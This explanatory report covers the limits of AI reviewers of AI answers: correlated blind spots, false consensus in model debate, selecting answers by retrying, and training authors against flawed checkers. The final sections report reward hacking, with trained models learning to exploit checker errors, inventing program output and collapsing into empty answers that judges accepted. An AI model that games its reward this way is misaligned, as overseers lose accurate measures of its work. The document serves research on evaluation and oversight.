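If some errors pass every time, even an unlimited number of reviews is not enough. Suppose a tenth of the wrong candidates contain such a blind spot. E[αᵏ] then never falls below 0.1, however large k becomes, and the share of accepted candidates that are correct can't exceed

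0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90.9%.

If a reviewer always misses 10% of errors, passing the whole series of reviews can multiply the odds that a candidate is correct by at most 1/0.1, or 10. Catching the other 90% more reliably gets the system to this limit sooner but does not raise it. The maximum probability that an accepted candidate is correct is also much lower when correct candidates are rare. If only one candidate in ten is correct, that maximum is 52.6%. On the mowing question, a reviewer that always overlooks the four unpaid mowings will still accept 40 dollars on the hundredth reading.

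It takes many verdicts to establish that an error is a true blind spot, meaning one the reviewer always accepts. Han simulated one reviewer that always accepted a tenth of the errors and another that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. In theory, the second would catch every error if it reviewed them enough times. The two were nearly indistinguishable with five verdicts per error, and the difference became clear only with 50. The distinction hardly matters for a system that uses five reviews, since an error that passes 97% of the time has an 86% chance of passing all five.

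Measuring the correlation between reviews takes much less work, because two verdicts per error are enough. If 30% of errors pass one review and 15.3% pass two, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.3²)/(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3. As with a single review, the errors have to be ones the author made.

### When more reviews do harm

Real reviewers also reject correct candidates, and each extra review removes more of them. If correct candidates have their own chances β of passing, the odds after k acceptances are

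p/(1 − p) × E[βᵏ]/E[αᵏ].

In Han's example, errors behave as before, and the reviewer accepts correct candidates 67% of the time on average, though the rate varies between candidates. The two middle columns below follow from Han's distributions.

| Reviews | Correct candidates that pass all | Wrong candidates that pass all | Share correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 30.0% | 69.0% |
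| 2 | 46.2% | 15.3% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 4.9% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% |

Another review helps only if the remaining correct candidates pass it more often than the remaining errors do. In the sixth review, the correct candidates still remaining pass 76.5% of the time and the errors 77.7%, so the accepted candidates become slightly less reliable. If all correct candidates had the same chance of passing each review, and all errors had the same lower chance, reliability would keep climbing towards 100%.

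Reliability would still decline if all correct candidates were equally likely to pass. If each had a two-thirds chance of passing each review, reliability would peak even earlier, at 75.7% after three reviews. The decline occurs because some errors pass more easily than others, and those that remain after repeated reviews are eventually more likely to pass than correct work is.

Han suggests that if the system can draw new candidates until one passes, false rejections only lead to extra attempts. Drawing more candidates gives the system an answer to return but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right, because the formula already describes the candidates that pass.

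In this example, losing correct candidates would be a serious problem well before reliability started to fall. Reliability is highest with five reviews, but by then 82% of the correct candidates have been discarded.

### Evidence from real reviewers

Han tested the theory only on simulated data. Using eight verdicts on each simulated error, the method predicted that 95.4% of accepted candidates would be correct after five reviews, and the true figure was 95.3%. The simulated errors followed the type of distribution that the method assumes, so this confirms that the method can recover a known correlation, but not that real reviewers behave this way. In July 2026 Han said a measurement on real models was in progress, but none seems to have appeared since.

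Two earlier results support the starting assumption that some errors are much more convincing than others. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro approved one wrong solution to the competition problem far more often than any solution with the most common wrong answer. When GPT-5-mini checked olympiad proofs repeatedly, it missed many more errors than it would have if the checks had been independent.

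Repetition is more useful for measuring how serious an objection is. Nie and colleagues varied the number of verdicts that OSVerify's validator gave on each reported error in research-level solutions. With no false rejections allowed, going from 10 to 30 verdicts raised the share of wrong solutions rejected from 38.7% to 56.5% with gpt-oss-120b, and from 13.6% to 52.3% with GPT-5-mini. The additional verdicts allowed a finer threshold between real errors and false objections, but they can't help with an error that nobody has reported.

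*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found that repeating an audit of general-purpose code caught more errors, with about the same number of false alarms for each additional error. That is better than Han's second example, where the second review rejects 1.4 correct candidates for each error it catches and the fifth rejects 3.5. Combining models from different families caught still more errors, but with more false alarms per error.

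The false acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the answer. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied systems in which a cheap model answers every question and a stronger one takes over when a reviewer rejects the answer. They had gpt-4o-mini review answers to GSM8K problems from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, without showing it the answer key. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The rate was about the same for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

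Rajput and colleagues attribute this to stronger models making subtler errors. The questions a stronger model gets wrong are also likely to be harder for the reviewer, and any mistakes in the answer key would make up more of a strong model's apparent errors. Whatever the cause, the rate measured on a weak author would be far too optimistic for a strong one.

Stronger reviewers caught many more errors. On hard MATH problems answered by the 7-billion-parameter model, gpt-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while gpt-4.1 and GPT-5-mini accepted between 5% and 9%. But gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. Rajput and colleagues argue that so many rejections cancel the savings from using a cheap model. Most of that cost comes from the cheap model's own errors, though, since a perfect reviewer would also have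 rejected 39% of the answers.

In another version of the experiment, the author trained on corrected copies of its rejected answers. The training made the author worse, but the error rate of the delivered answers, as estimated from the reviewer's verdicts, stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. These figures come from a single training run, so the exact numbers could change, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Every statistic based on the reviewer's verdicts counts an accepted error as a right answer, and more verdicts from the same reviewer can't correct that.

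### An error that twelve reviews missed

In number theory, the Manin constant is a whole number attached to certain elliptic curves. Manin conjectured that it is always 1 or −1, and the question stayed open for more than 50 years. *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) gives a proof that AI models found after a good deal of prompting. Chi checked the draft in 12 independent runs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and every run reported no mistakes.

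Shurui Liu, who worked on both the paper and OSVerify, then ran OSVerify on the same draft with the older model GPT-5.6 Sol. It found a false claim that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers. The claim affected three places in the proof, and OSVerify suggested a repair. Another OSVerify run with GPT-6 Astra found nothing more. Nie and colleagues write that human reviewers had also missed the mistake, although the paper's own account mentions only the AI checks.

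An error with a 30% chance of passing each review would pass 12 independent reviews about once in two million attempts. An error would need about a 94% chance of passing each review to have an even chance of passing all 12. The two models that checked this error were therefore probably almost unable to detect it. The estimate is rough because people tend to report errors that survived many checks and rarely write up those caught early.

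OSVerify divided the proof into parts and tested each objection separately, but it also ran on a model that none of the 12 checks had used. Either change could have exposed the error, so the case doesn't show why OSVerify succeeded. It does suggest that a thirteenth check of the same kind would have been a poor use of money.

Shurui Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a similar case with a more serious outcome. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by Kamnitzer, the coding agent Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof.

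Both accounts come from people who built OSVerify. A fair comparison would also count the errors that ordinary reviews caught and OSVerify missed.

### How much reviewers miss today

The best reviewers have improved so quickly that any estimate of their error rate soon goes out of date. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured this for policy evaluation papers, which estimate the effect of a policy such as a tax or a law. Their project had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers, too many to check by hand. They listed error types in the CRED codebook (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and built a benchmark to measure recall, the share of known errors that a reviewer finds.

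| Reviewer | Recall |
|---|---|
| First reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier | around 30% |
| Best models by February 2026 | about 83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 99% |

The cost fell too. The cheapest way to find half of the errors became about 90 times cheaper within a year.

On this benchmark, recall was 99% for papers with a single error, so there was almost nothing left to find in a second review of those papers. Recall falls when a paper has several errors. The reviewers' confidence scores also did not match how often the reviewers were right, so a user could not rely on a high score to decide which papers don't need a human reader.

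High recall can also come with many false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, so there is no precision figure to go with the 99%. In a different test, reported in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol caught 46 of the 47 planted defects that reached its review, more than any other model tested, but it also rejected 40 of 69 sound code changes. The task and instructions were different, so the result may not carry over to economics papers.

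### Why planted errors can be too easy

The name of CRED's "single-error pool" suggests that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott planted one error in each paper, though they do not say so in their abstract. Researchers usually plant errors to measure recall, because calculating recall requires a complete list of the errors, and nobody has such a list for ordinary papers.

The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60.0% of 90 errors that the researchers had inserted into papers. In 60 published papers without inserted errors, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human readers confirmed 263 of them. Its precision on real errors was therefore 83.2%, but this result doesn't measure how many other real errors it missed.

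Recall on planted errors may overstate how well a reviewer catches real ones. Changing one number or claim in a finished paper can create inconsistencies, such as a table that no longer matches the text. A model that makes an error while writing will usually build the rest of the argument on it, which leaves no inconsistency to find. Unlike planted errors, a model's own errors are also ones it failed to recognize as wrong, and a reviewer trained on similar data may be just as likely to miss them.

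Some benchmarks select errors that a reviewer has already caught. The astrophysics test, for example, includes 11 errors taken from objections that its reviewer raised during earlier work.

Planting errors can also make precision look too low. Song compared reviews in new and old sessions on a benchmark of 150 planted errors. When a reviewer correctly reported a defect that was already in the original work, the scoring counted the report as a false alarm.

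A test on real conference papers found much larger gaps. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. The combined reviews left out between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. Weaknesses are partly a matter of opinion, so these figures don't directly measure missed errors, but none of the weaknesses were planted, and the eight models together fell well short of 99%.

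## When agreement is not evidence

The false claim in the draft on the Manin constant passed 12 reviews because no reviewer noticed it. An error can also get through when a reviewer notices it but drops the objection while discussing it with another model.

Suppose a solution to a mowing problem gives the answer as 40 dollars. One model approves it, but a second objects that the neighbour pays nothing for the first four mowings. The first replies that the arithmetic is sound because 10 × 4 is 40, and the second withdraws its objection. Both models now accept the answer, but neither has given a reason to think that 40 is right. This is false consensus, meaning agreement that does not rest on evidence about the candidate solution.

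A blind spot doesn't show up in the transcript, because the objection never comes up. In the mowing exchange, which is a case of false consensus, the objection comes up and then disappears. Fixing a blind spot takes a different kind of reviewer, but false consensus may only require different rules for settling a disagreement.

### A reviewer and a critic

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, ran into this failure while testing a small coding system in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role. An author writes a program and a reviewer lists its faults. A critic then says which of these faults are not real and which faults the reviewer missed. The reviewer responds, and the exchange continues, with no edits to the program, until the two agree or reach a limit of five rounds. If they agree straight away that there are no faults, the system accepts the program. Otherwise the author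 revises it and a new review begins.

Qiu and Gill compared this design with simpler ones on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, 57 of them rated hard. In MARS, an existing method, three reviewers work separately and a fourth model weighs their reports.

| Method | Model roles | Problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Author criticises its own program | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
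| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 of 57 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 of 57 |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 43 of 57 |

Self-criticism and one or two reviewers made no real difference. With a reviewer and a critic, the system solved about ten more problems than with no review, eight of them hard. Its lead over MARS is about five problems, which could be chance. (One passage in the paper gives MARS 85%, but the other figures fit 82%.)

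Some of the gain may come from the extra revisions rather than from the critic. With one or two reviewers, the author revised its program once, but with a critic it could keep revising until a review found no problems. Qiu and Gill did not test a single reviewer with the same number of revisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's contribution.

### Two ways to agree wrongly

The same design came last at reviewing real code changes. SWE-PRBench contains 100 proposed changes from GitHub, and GPT-5.2 judges how well a model's comments match those of the human reviewers. The reviewer and critic had an F1 score of 0.457, compared with 0.495 for one reviewer, 0.501 for MARS and 0.503 for two reviewers.

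Qiu and Gill describe two cases that show what went wrong. In the first, the reviewer reported one real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. The system turned each bug and concern into a separate comment, and the judge marked three of the five comments as fabricated. The F1 score for this change was 0.250.

In the second case, the reviewer approved the change and the critic raised a concern, which Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer answered with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. That review had an F1 of 0.286, while MARS caught the bug and scored 0.667.

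In the first case, the two models agreed too readily on weak objections. Only in the second did a model give up a correct one. In both, the exchange ended once the models agreed, and neither had to show that the code supported its position.

Weak comments probably do less harm on LiveCodeBench, where only the final program counts and the author can ignore a bad suggestion, than on SWE-PRBench, where the comments are what is judged. The judge may also be too harsh, since it can mark down a valid comment that the human reviewer didn't make.

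### Making disagreement cite code

Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts and left the rest of the design alone. The critic had been able to agree or disagree. Now it had three verdicts to choose from, each with its own rule for the reviewer's response:

- **Agreement.** The reviewer keeps all of its findings unchanged.
- **Disagreement with evidence.** The critic cites code that contradicts a finding, and the reviewer revises or drops the finding.
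- **Disagreement with a concern.** The critic doubts a finding but can't cite code against it. The reviewer must either cite code that confirms the bug and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding.

With these rules, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. A confident tone is no longer enough to settle a dispute over a finding, and a tentative finding is dropped unless it gains support. OSVerify instead avoids the problem by having its validator judge each objection without dialogue.

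Under the new prompt, the reviewer must also include any bug that the critic adds. This requirement addresses the second case directly and is unrelated to citing evidence. Qiu and Gill did not test the changes separately or report how often each failure occurred, so it isn't clear which instruction helped most.

The improvement may also be smaller on new code. Qiu and Gill revised the prompts after studying failures on this benchmark, then measured the result on the same 100 changes. They did not revise the other methods in this way. The lead over two reviewers is only 0.030, with no error bars, and all the results come from one model.

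Citing evidence does not guarantee a sound verdict either. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, the small reviewer quoted a condition and then overlooked it.

A larger test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Qiu and Gill gave the coding agent Claude Code written instructions for the original two-verdict version. With these instructions, the agent solved 75.2% of the issues, compared with 72.6% using MARS and 71.6% without a review. It solved 18 more issues than without a review but used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

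Two of the issues show how much depends on the critic. In the plotting library Matplotlib, a function wiped settings that users wanted to keep. The agent without a review and the one using MARS both wrote patches that restored some settings afterwards, and both patches failed the tests. The reviewer in the third system made the same mistake, but the critic caught it, and the author removed the step that wiped the settings.

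In the other issue, from the astronomy library Astropy, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a function separately. The critic did not object that this case was outside the issue. The author's changes to cover it failed tests that a simpler patch had passed.

### Debate compared with a vote

Researchers have studied conversation between models more thoroughly in debates over answers. In the usual version, several models answer a question separately, read each other's responses and revise their own. After a few rounds, the system takes a majority vote. Voting alone improves accuracy, so a fair test compares debate with a vote taken without debate.

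Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. They tested nine versions of debate, and the table shows the one with the highest average. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 open models on five tasks. They compared three models debating for three rounds with a vote over nine separate samples, so both methods produced nine responses. The table averages their results on the four tasks that a program can score.

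| Test | Single answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, copies of one model | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 80 teams of different models | – | 88.4% | 89.4% |

Debate beat a single answer wherever the table allows the comparison, but it never beat voting. The gap between debate and voting in the first row is unusually large. Qwen2.5-7B scored 99% on simple arithmetic with voting and 76% with debate, but the two methods scored almost the same on the other six benchmarks. With Llama, voting scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks.

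Ferreira and colleagues found that debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, mostly because the models had to read each other's responses. For teams of different models, debate scored 1.04 points lower than the vote, a small but probably real difference (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). A vote can take advantage of the models' less correlated errors without any discussion.

Not every comparison favours voting. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better on average, but many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

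Technical faults can also make debate look worse than it is. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, long transcripts filled some models' context windows (the most text a model can process at once). Those models returned empty answers, which were scored as wrong. In one comparison, fixing this shrank debate's deficit from 1.84 points to 0.06. Older studies that did not check for this problem may have underrated debate.

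Most of the benefit comes early. In a test with ten mixed teams, Ferreira and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then level off. *Voting or Consensus* (2025) found that accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell with more rounds.

### More agreement, fewer right answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured both agreement and accuracy. Ten copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasoning before revising. In one control, each copy saw only its own previous answer, and in another, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 100 hard questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

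| Before revising, each copy read | Accuracy of the vote | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nine other responses to the question | 60.7% | 90.1% |
| Its own previous answer only | 66.7% | 81.7% |
| Responses to unrelated problems | 65.0% | 80.5% |

The least accurate of the three groups had the most internal agreement. The seven models in Shu's test also agreed more after seeing each other's verdicts, but their accuracy barely changed.

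During the debate, the copies gave up 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna treat this as a gain for the individual copies and blame the vote for the poor team result. But a model that is right 60% of the time has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Out of 100 answers, it would lose 7.7 right ones (60 × 0.129) and fix 7.6 wrong ones (40 × 0.189). The discussion therefore barely changed how often each copy was right, but it made the copies more alike.

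Debate did no better than separate revision with the other two models, though for Llama-3.1-8B the difference could be chance. The copies saw only about 140 tokens of each other's reasoning, and full arguments might have helped more.

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why debate might not help. They give each model a weight for every possible answer and assume it picks answers in proportion to these weights. After each round, the model adds one to an answer's weight for every peer that gave it. Let pₜ be the model's probability of giving the right answer after round t. If its peers are right as often as it is, then

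E[pₜ | earlier rounds] = pₜ₋₁.

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Suppose a model's weights on the mowing question add up to 10, with 3 on the right answer. Five peers, each right 30% of the time, add 1.5 to the right answer on average and 3.5 to the wrong ones. The expected probability of the right answer is then (3 + 1.5)/(10 + 5), which is still 0.3. A particular debate can drift towards the right answer or a wrong one, but on average the probability of the right answer doesn't change.

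This result depends heavily on the assumption that models are influenced by how many others gave each answer, but not by the reasons behind it. In a debate, one good argument is supposed to outweigh several bad answers. Even so, Choi and colleagues found that average accuracy stayed roughly flat between rounds, as the theory predicts.

Ferreira and colleagues' data fit the theory less well. Of the answers, 7.6% changed from wrong to right and 4.0% changed from right to wrong. Conformity could produce this pattern, since following the majority fixes more answers than it spoils when the majority is usually right. Conformity does not explain as well why teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for copies of one model. Some of these models may have recognised a better argument. A vote over nine samples was still at least as accurate overall.

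Choi and colleagues also tested how accurate debate could be if no model gave up a right answer. They used the answer key to lock in each right answer as soon as it appeared. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B reached 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for the plain vote and about 71% for an ordinary debate. This method requires knowing the answers, but it shows how much accuracy debate loses when models abandon correct answers.

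In a version of debate that works without the answer key, each model was told to keep its answer if it matched the majority. This brought debate close to the accuracy of a majority vote. But this rule can't recover a correct answer held by a minority, which a reviewer must do when the most common answer is wrong.

### Nine adjudicators

In December 2026, Newsroom America reported that nine AI adjudicators who had read reviews written by other models unanimously recommended accepting a paper that a conference had rejected. When they read the original human reviews instead, most agreed with the conference.

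*Second Opinions or Echoes* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models left out many of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. The study also simulated the later stages of peer review, in which authors reply, reviewers discuss the paper and an area chair decides. The models' scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores, and the errors the models had shared at the start persisted.

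The eight models individually agreed with human reviewers about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but together they were equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. This was because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors.

The rejected paper is a single case, but the overall figures show the same pattern. According to Newsroom America, all nine adjudicators disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because the conference had used those same human reviews to make its decisions. An adjudicator who read them was therefore more likely to reach the same decision, whether or not it was right.

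Disagreeing with a conference also doesn't prove that a review is wrong. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than expert human reviews on every measure they could construct. Both studies can be right, because eight good reviews add little to each other if they miss the same things.

The unanimous verdict could therefore have come from a blind spot, false consensus or a mistake by the conference. If none of the AI reviews mentioned a fatal weakness, the adjudicators had no correct objection to abandon, so their agreement would not be false consensus. The discussion stage is clearer evidence of false consensus, because the scores converged without becoming more accurate by the study's own standard.

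Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. This is a reason not to expect too much from Qiu and Gill's new prompts, although the tasks differ. A code reviewer can often settle a dispute by pointing to a line, while the merit of a paper is partly a matter of opinion.

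### Assigned and sincere dissent

Telling someone to disagree has limited effects in human groups too. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the majority. In some groups, but not all, the other members knew what the advocate really thought. The researchers measured the number and quality of the groups' solutions.

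Sincere dissent produced more and better solutions. Varol (2018), in a popular summary of this research, writes that groups with an appointed devil's advocate were hardly more original than groups with no dissenter.

The quality of the arguments does not seem to explain the difference. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. The experimenters wrote all the other members' messages in advance and kept the dissenter's arguments identical in both versions, changing only whether participants believed the dissenter meant them. In earlier work by Nemeth's group, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for their original view. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*,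 is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

A model told to find faults has the same job as a devil's advocate, but the human experiments are only partly comparable. They measured how dissent affected the thinking of the people who heard it, while a reviewer's main task is to find errors. An objection about the four unpaid mowings is correct whether or not anyone means it. The system designer can also choose not to tell the model reading the objection that another model was instructed to object.

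The parallel is closer when the objection has to persuade another model. An assigned critic has no position of its own and can drop a correct objection at the first confident reply, as happened in Qiu and Gill's second case. A model that solves the problem separately and gets a different answer, as Liu's panel members could, may be closest to a sincere dissenter. It disagrees without being told to, and the other models can check its worked solution.

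## When answers are selected or trained to pass the review

A reviewer's error rates are measured on one set of answers. They may no longer hold once its verdicts are used to select answers or to train the model that writes them, because both processes favour whatever the reviewer accepts.

### Retrying until something passes

Suppose the reviewer from the mowing example, which accepts 80% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones, checks new candidates until one passes. If half of the attempts at a question are correct, the accepted answer is right 73% of the time. If only one attempt in a hundred is correct, the accepted answer is right 2.6% of the time. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 2.7 in both cases, but when the odds start at 1 to 99, they rise only to 2.7 to 99.

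Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, β and α the reviewer's acceptance rates for correct and wrong candidates, and s = pβ + (1 − p)α the chance that an attempt passes. With up to N attempts, the system returns a right answer with probability

(pβ/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The factor pβ/s is the same as for a single review, whatever N is. On the harder question, ten attempts give a 97% chance that at least one passes, but less than a 10% chance that any is correct.

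Retrying also changes which questions the accepted answers come from. For a batch with 50 questions of each kind, the table shows the expected number of acceptances at different attempts.

| Attempt | Accepted, easier questions | Accepted, harder questions | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 27.5 | 15.3 | 48% |
| 3rd | 5.6 | 7.4 | 33% |
| 5th | 1.1 | 3.6 | 19% |
| 10th | 0.02 | 0.6 | 5% |

Answers to the easier questions pass review first, so later acceptances come mostly from harder questions, where nearly every accepted answer is wrong. Someone who tested the system on first attempts would greatly overestimate the accuracy of answers that pass later.

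Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. Many researchers hoped that a cheap model could match an expensive one by generating programs until one passed the tests. Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval, used the benchmark's own tests as the reviewer, and then checked correctness with a much larger set of tests. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

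The more attempts a model needed, the more often the program that passed was wrong. Some weaker models could not match a single GPT-4o attempt, however many times they retried, because their accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first ones. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing was free. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and it was much weaker for some model families than for others.

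Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of accepted programs were wrong when the model writing them was weak. Iyengar used the same data to measure the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, which was higher for strong models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

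For reviewers that give a score, part of the problem is where to set the threshold. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, models trained to score answers, on wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did, which is what chance would produce. Tests that a program either passes or fails have no threshold, so they can't be adjusted this way.

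Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The judges disagreed more on GPQA, where the same change raised final accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates per question.

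False rejections do much less harm when the author can try again. With a single attempt per software issue, filtering patches through a reviewer lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because a rejected correct patch had no replacement. With several attempts, Iyengar's method for choosing a threshold worked best with a strict threshold.

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, shows that on hard questions a checker does much more harm by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. Bae studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many questions when a checker confirms each success. Using a related model's past results to choose which unsolved question to try next raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The gain remained when the checker rejected 20% of right answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. A false rejection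 uses up another attempt, while a false acceptance ends work on the question with a wrong answer. If one attempt in a hundred is correct, a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers will accept about five of them for every correct attempt. Most of the reward models Bae tested on hard problems barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

Developers also use reviewers to train authors, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. In a common method, the author writes a group of answers to each question and the reviewer gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

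A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training the author to pass the review reinforces accepted answers equally, whether they are right or wrong. It can therefore make the mistakes that the reviewer misses more common, whereas retrying can only select mistakes the author already makes.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the author can learn to trigger can stop it from improving or destroy its ability to do the task.

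If the reviewer's errors are random, a right answer receives an average reward of β and a wrong one α, so the difference that the author learns from shrinks from 1 to β − α. With the reviewer from the earlier example, the difference is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so learning should run at about half speed. If α exceeded β, training would favor wrong answers.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, so correct answers were rewarded 60% of the time and wrong ones 40%, a difference of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, which the simple formula does not predict.

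### Errors the author can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of checker error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can compute every right answer, and planted one kind of error at a time in the checker. The table gives the final accuracies that Gupta and Joshi report for this experiment, compared with 85.6% when the models were trained with an accurate checker.

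| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in one format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls below the accurate checker's result |
| Accepts any answer with a word linked to a harmless habit | Stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a word linked to a harmful habit | Collapses to 0.6% |

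Systematic false rejections did little lasting damage because the answering model could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, the false acceptance rate α rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps. By then almost every answer in a group earned the reward, so most rewards were close to the group average and the author had little left to learn from. The rate of random errors can't rise this way, because nothing the author does makes them more likely.

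Whether training stalls or collapses depends on what kind of answers the reviewer's error rewards. Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging the advantages that answers containing a given phrase would have had under a perfect checker. If the average is positive, answers with the phrase tend to be right, and rewarding them does limited harm. In the run that collapsed, the rewarded word led the model to write program code that nobody ran and invent its output, and rewarding this taught the model to stop doing the arithmetic. Harmful phrases that were rare at the start usually faded, because answers containing them received too little from the correct part of the reward.

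The checker's error rate before training did not reliably predict how well training went. In one test, the checker accepted answers that were too high or too low, as long as they were within a certain distance of the correct one. Egashira and colleagues then made it reject errors in one of those directions, so it accepted fewer wrong answers. Training went worse, probably because the reward now consistently pushed the answering model towards errors in the other direction.

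These errors were artificial and the task was simple, but model-based reviewers can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite training runs against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Five of the ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Incomplete software tests did much less damage in another experiment they review. The tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points and left accuracy on stronger tests almost unchanged. Wrong programs that passed the incomplete tests did not become more common over 800 steps, so training apparently did not lead the model to exploit their gaps.

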